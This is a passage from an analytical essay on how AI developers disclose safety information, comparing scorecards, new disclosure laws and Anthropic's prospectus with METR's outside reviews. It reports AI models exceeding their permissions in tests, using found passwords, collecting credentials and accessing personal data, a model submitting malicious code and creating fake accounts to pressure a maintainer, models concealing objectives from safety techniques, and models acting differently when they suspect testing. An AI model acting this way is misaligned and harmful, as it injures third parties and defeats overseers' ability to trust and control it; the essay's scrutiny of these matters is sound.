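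The grades for current harms are less circular, because they rely more on incidents and on safety tests that outsiders run. On these grades, Meta drops from fourth place to joint sixth, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which disclose less. This is some evidence that a company can disclose more than its competitors and still have worse results. But the grades also reflect how widely a company's products are used. Meta's products have billions of users, and part of its poor grade comes from harm to children on its platforms.

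The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It does not grade how much they invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

Companies make a similar point when they score badly. In July 2025 Google DeepMind told the Guardian that its safety work went well beyond what such scorecards had captured. That is probably true, but it would also be true of most of the other companies. When Reuters asked about the December 2025 index, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable, and xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". None of these answers challenged a particular score or offered new evidence. Companies have a better chance to do both in the survey, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return it in 2026.

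### Laws that require developers to publish

Scorecards would be less circular if every developer had to disclose the same things and faced a penalty for lying. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, moves in that direction, as do New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

| Rule | What the developer publishes | What it gives the authorities | Maximum penalty |
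|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A safety framework, which it reviews every year, and a report on each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Much the same | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
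| Code of practice (EU) | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and model reports | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, the largest developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights, the area where companies scored worst in the White House study. If they make a major change to their framework, they must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. That should make it harder for them to drop a threshold or a promise unnoticed.

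SB 53 also bars a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The state can enforce this without showing that investors relied on the statement or lost money, both of which shareholders generally must show in a securities fraud suit. The law also applies to private companies. New York's law similarly lets the attorney general sue over false statements.

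It may still be hard to prove that a company has broken its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a company that promised only to "consider" a pause can comply by discussing one. The penalty also gives lawyers a reason to prefer such wording. But the penalty cannot explain all the recent weakening, because in April 2025, before California had passed the law, OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors.

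The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $100 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $3 billion, 3,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The code is voluntary and Meta refused to sign it, but the AI Act's duties still apply to Meta. The Act also lets the European Commission fine developers for giving it incorrect or misleading information, starting in August 2026.

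Investors will see only part of what the companies report. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish in California. Under the EU code, the full reports on each model go to the Commission's AI Office. Officials there can ask why a company considered a model safe enough to release and compare the answer with its test results, while investors may get only a summary that the company wrote.

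## Anthropic's prospectus checked against outside evidence

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, while evaluators from METR were still studying the company's internal data. Investors can therefore compare the prospectus, which carries the strictest liability for false statements, with METR's review from the same weeks.

Anthropic has changed its prospectus since October, filing amendments on November 2 and November 10. The company notes on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Buyers can sue over the version in force when the registration takes effect, so Anthropic had a strong reason to correct its drafts before then.

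### What fills 69,800 words

The risk factors take up about 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. For comparison, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports 50,400 words of risk factors for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when they went public.

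Much of the risk factors section has little to do with safety. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) counts nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself. They cover weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Other risk factors cover staff retention, computing contracts and opposition to data centres. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the document closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and found much of it repetitive. The word count is therefore a poor guide to how much Anthropic discloses about safety, let alone how careful it is.

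The safety warnings are blunt compared with those in other filings. Anthropic told investors that without proper safeguards, advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a passage that ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes at length. It also warned that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

Some of the warnings explain how safety work could fail. In passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic writes that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could therefore undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so its ability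 to measure their alignment may decline. This warning suggests that Anthropic has tried to measure alignment, since a developer that never had would have little reason to write it.

The founders' letter is vaguer. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the founders describing Anthropic as a "deeply values-driven organization", founded in large part to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The letter is part of the prospectus and so subject to strict liability, but that makes little difference to a claim about values, which a court would probably treat as puffery.

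The commitments on governance are firmer, because Anthropic has written them into its legal structure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally chooses a majority of the directors. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

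### Warnings, commitments and past events

The table sorts some of the filing's statements, including one that Anthropic added in November.

| Type | What Anthropic told investors | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures | No, and any frontier developer could write it |
| Warning | A misaligned model could undermine safety research | Only with access to internal records |
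| Commitment | It will use its safety framework and a published safety roadmap | Partly, from the reports it publishes |
| Commitment | It will let outside evaluators work inside the company | Yes, because the evaluators can describe their access |
| Past event | Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests | Yes, if the organisations affected come forward |
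| Past event | People have circumvented its safeguards | Yes, from published examples |
| Past event | It failed to notice an earlier acceleration in its research until afterwards | Only with access to internal records |

The prospectus's reports of past events are its most unusual disclosures. Companies identified the incident itself in only about 1% of the cases Chincholikar and Chawla studied. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins before selling any shares to the public.

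It may have done so partly because of the Ninth Circuit's rule against warning that something "could" happen when the company knows it has already happened. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as a careful lawyer would advise under that rule. Almost any developer could truthfully write the same sentence, so the account of the four models is much more informative.

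### How Anthropic's account of its research speed changed

The clearest test concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next, the company has less time to test and secure each one. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore includes a threshold for this acceleration. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects one year of progress to equal two years at the earlier pace, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change.

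| Date in 2026 | Document | Account of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | S-1 | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | Two METR reviews | Models were probably improving about twice as fast, and Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July |
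| November 9 | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models |

In the first amendment, Anthropic added an admission to what had been only a warning. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment added third-quarter results along with the new safety text. METR had finished its work at the company on October 29, and Anthropic had the right to redact the findings before publication, so it may have known what METR was about to publish.

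The November 9 and November 10 statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But a reader who saw only the safety report could easily have thought Anthropic was below the threshold.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. An investor reading the second amendment could learn something important about safety that the company had not announced to the general public. This is the best evidence in the case that a filing can carry information about safety. Most of that information concerns exposure, because it shows how fast the company's technology is advancing. It also shows that Anthropic applied its own policy and reported an unwelcome result.

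Four days before the news, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, and based the conclusion on METR's public findings and the text of Anthropic's policy.

### Why "less than a factor of 2" was incomplete

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of 2, which was literally true but left out something important. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one set of figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

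Suppose a benchmark score used to rise by 10 points a year. The threshold would then be 20 points a year, and a factor of 1.97 would mean 19.7. "Less than 2" would also be true if the score were rising by 11 points a year, which would be little cause for concern. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's main estimate for the period since October 2025 is a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to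 benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In the example, if the score now rose by 20 points a year, AI would account for about eight of the ten extra points, and the score would rise by about 12 points a year without AI.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. The dispute was about whether readers could tell how close Anthropic was to it.

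In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the use of a small staff survey and thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. The later threshold decision concerned this possibility.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

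METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed computing power, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered.

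The redacted material included forecasts for future models. This is a serious gap because Anthropic based its November 10 decision partly on what it expected from future models, so investors cannot check the reasoning behind the decision. The amendment doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The argument is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be valuable to any competitor. But it also means that companies may often have the most reason to withhold the evidence most useful for judging this risk. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

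Even so, the review is stronger evidence than a scorecard based on published documents. Its conclusions were partly unfavourable to Anthropic, and Anthropic allowed them to be published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review, had weaker safeguards. Anthropic made no redactions, but it could have vetoed publication, and the reviewers had seen only the internal report, not the data behind it.

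### A dropped promise to pause, followed by a delay

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Its current policy separates what the company plans to do itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The October prospectus seems consistent with this. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators but said it would slow down in other ways only if the rest of the industry did too. Investors who read the prospectus had little reason to expect a pause.

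On November 30 Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

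So Anthropic did more than its policy promised. One explanation is that it dropped a binding promise for legal or competitive reasons but was still willing to slow down. Another is that the delay was too minor to be strong evidence of that willingness. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

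Anthropic announced the delay 20 days after the second amendment, so the company could not have disclosed it there as a completed decision. Outsiders can check the pause in releases by watching what the company releases. They cannot see when pretraining starts or how long researchers wait before using a new model, but evaluators inside the company could check both.

The dispute with the US government is a better test of whether Anthropic will keep a commitment when doing so hurts the company. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

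Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ended. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes a broader warning that the company's stance on safety could bring political backlash. Anthropic's commitment to the restrictions would have been much harder to imitate than a statement of values for a company that expected to give in as soon as they became expensive. However, the commitment concerns what customers may do with the models, and is little evidence of how well Anthropic tests or secures them.

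### Models that attacked real targets during tests

According to Mills, Anthropic's disclosure about its four models describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

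That reassurance is limited, because a model can do serious damage while pursuing its assigned task. The UK AI Security Institute found an example in July, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), no harm resulted.

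When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much better they would behave in real use.

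Mills does not say whether the institute's test was one of the four cases in the prospectus, though the password case is clearly not the same as that test. Outside the prospectus, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). An investor could learn from the prospectus that Claude models had broken into real systems, but the institute's replays are more useful for judging safety because they show that a simple warning to the model did not prevent the behaviour.

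### Candour without binding commitments

Mills calls the prospectus "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. They are judging it by different standards. The warnings are extreme compared with those in other prospectuses. But Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, while the prospectus's passage on existential risk gives no probability and attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company.

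The strongest public criticism came on November 18, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories, including Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the organisers also cited the removal of the pause commitments. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

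The number of signatures shows what people think of Anthropic, not how it handles its models. But the prospectus supports part of the critics' argument. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic can describe a danger honestly and still increase it, because none of its warnings obliges it to slow down. The critics wrote their statement before the November 30 delay.

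Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus treats harm to other people mainly as a cost to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would explain who checks AI systems' work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule the systems. The law does not require such a statement in a prospectus, so its absence is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular. The company also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", so fuller disclosure could increase its legal risk.

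### Comparison with SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX's prospectus is the closest comparison, because SpaceX owns xAI, which develops Grok. Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors in more than 250 pages, or at most 15%, compared with 93 of 335 pages (28%) in Anthropic's. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, so the pages on Grok's risks must be fewer still. These page counts don't show what SpaceX wrote about Grok, which would matter more than the length.

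Anthropic also scored much higher than xAI in the latest AI Safety Index. But two companies are too few to show that longer risk sections go with better safety practice. OpenAI would be a more useful comparison, but it apparently had not filed publicly by late October, when Huxiu described Anthropic as the first of several American AI companies to do so.

Without comparable filings from other developers, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for Anthropic's warnings, and a careless developer with the same lawyers might have written most of them. One case can still disprove a general claim, such as that investor filings never contain new information about AI safety. It can also show that a true statement left out something important, as the August report did. But it cannot show how often filings contain new information or leave out something important, and Anthropic is probably not typical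 because it has built its reputation on safety and invited evaluators in.

The threshold decision gives investors something more specific to check. Under its policy, Anthropic plans at this stage to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also aims to be better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bug-bounty programs combined. In the November 10 amendment, it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and promised further reports. Those reports, and the outside reviews of them, should show how much of the plan it has carried out.
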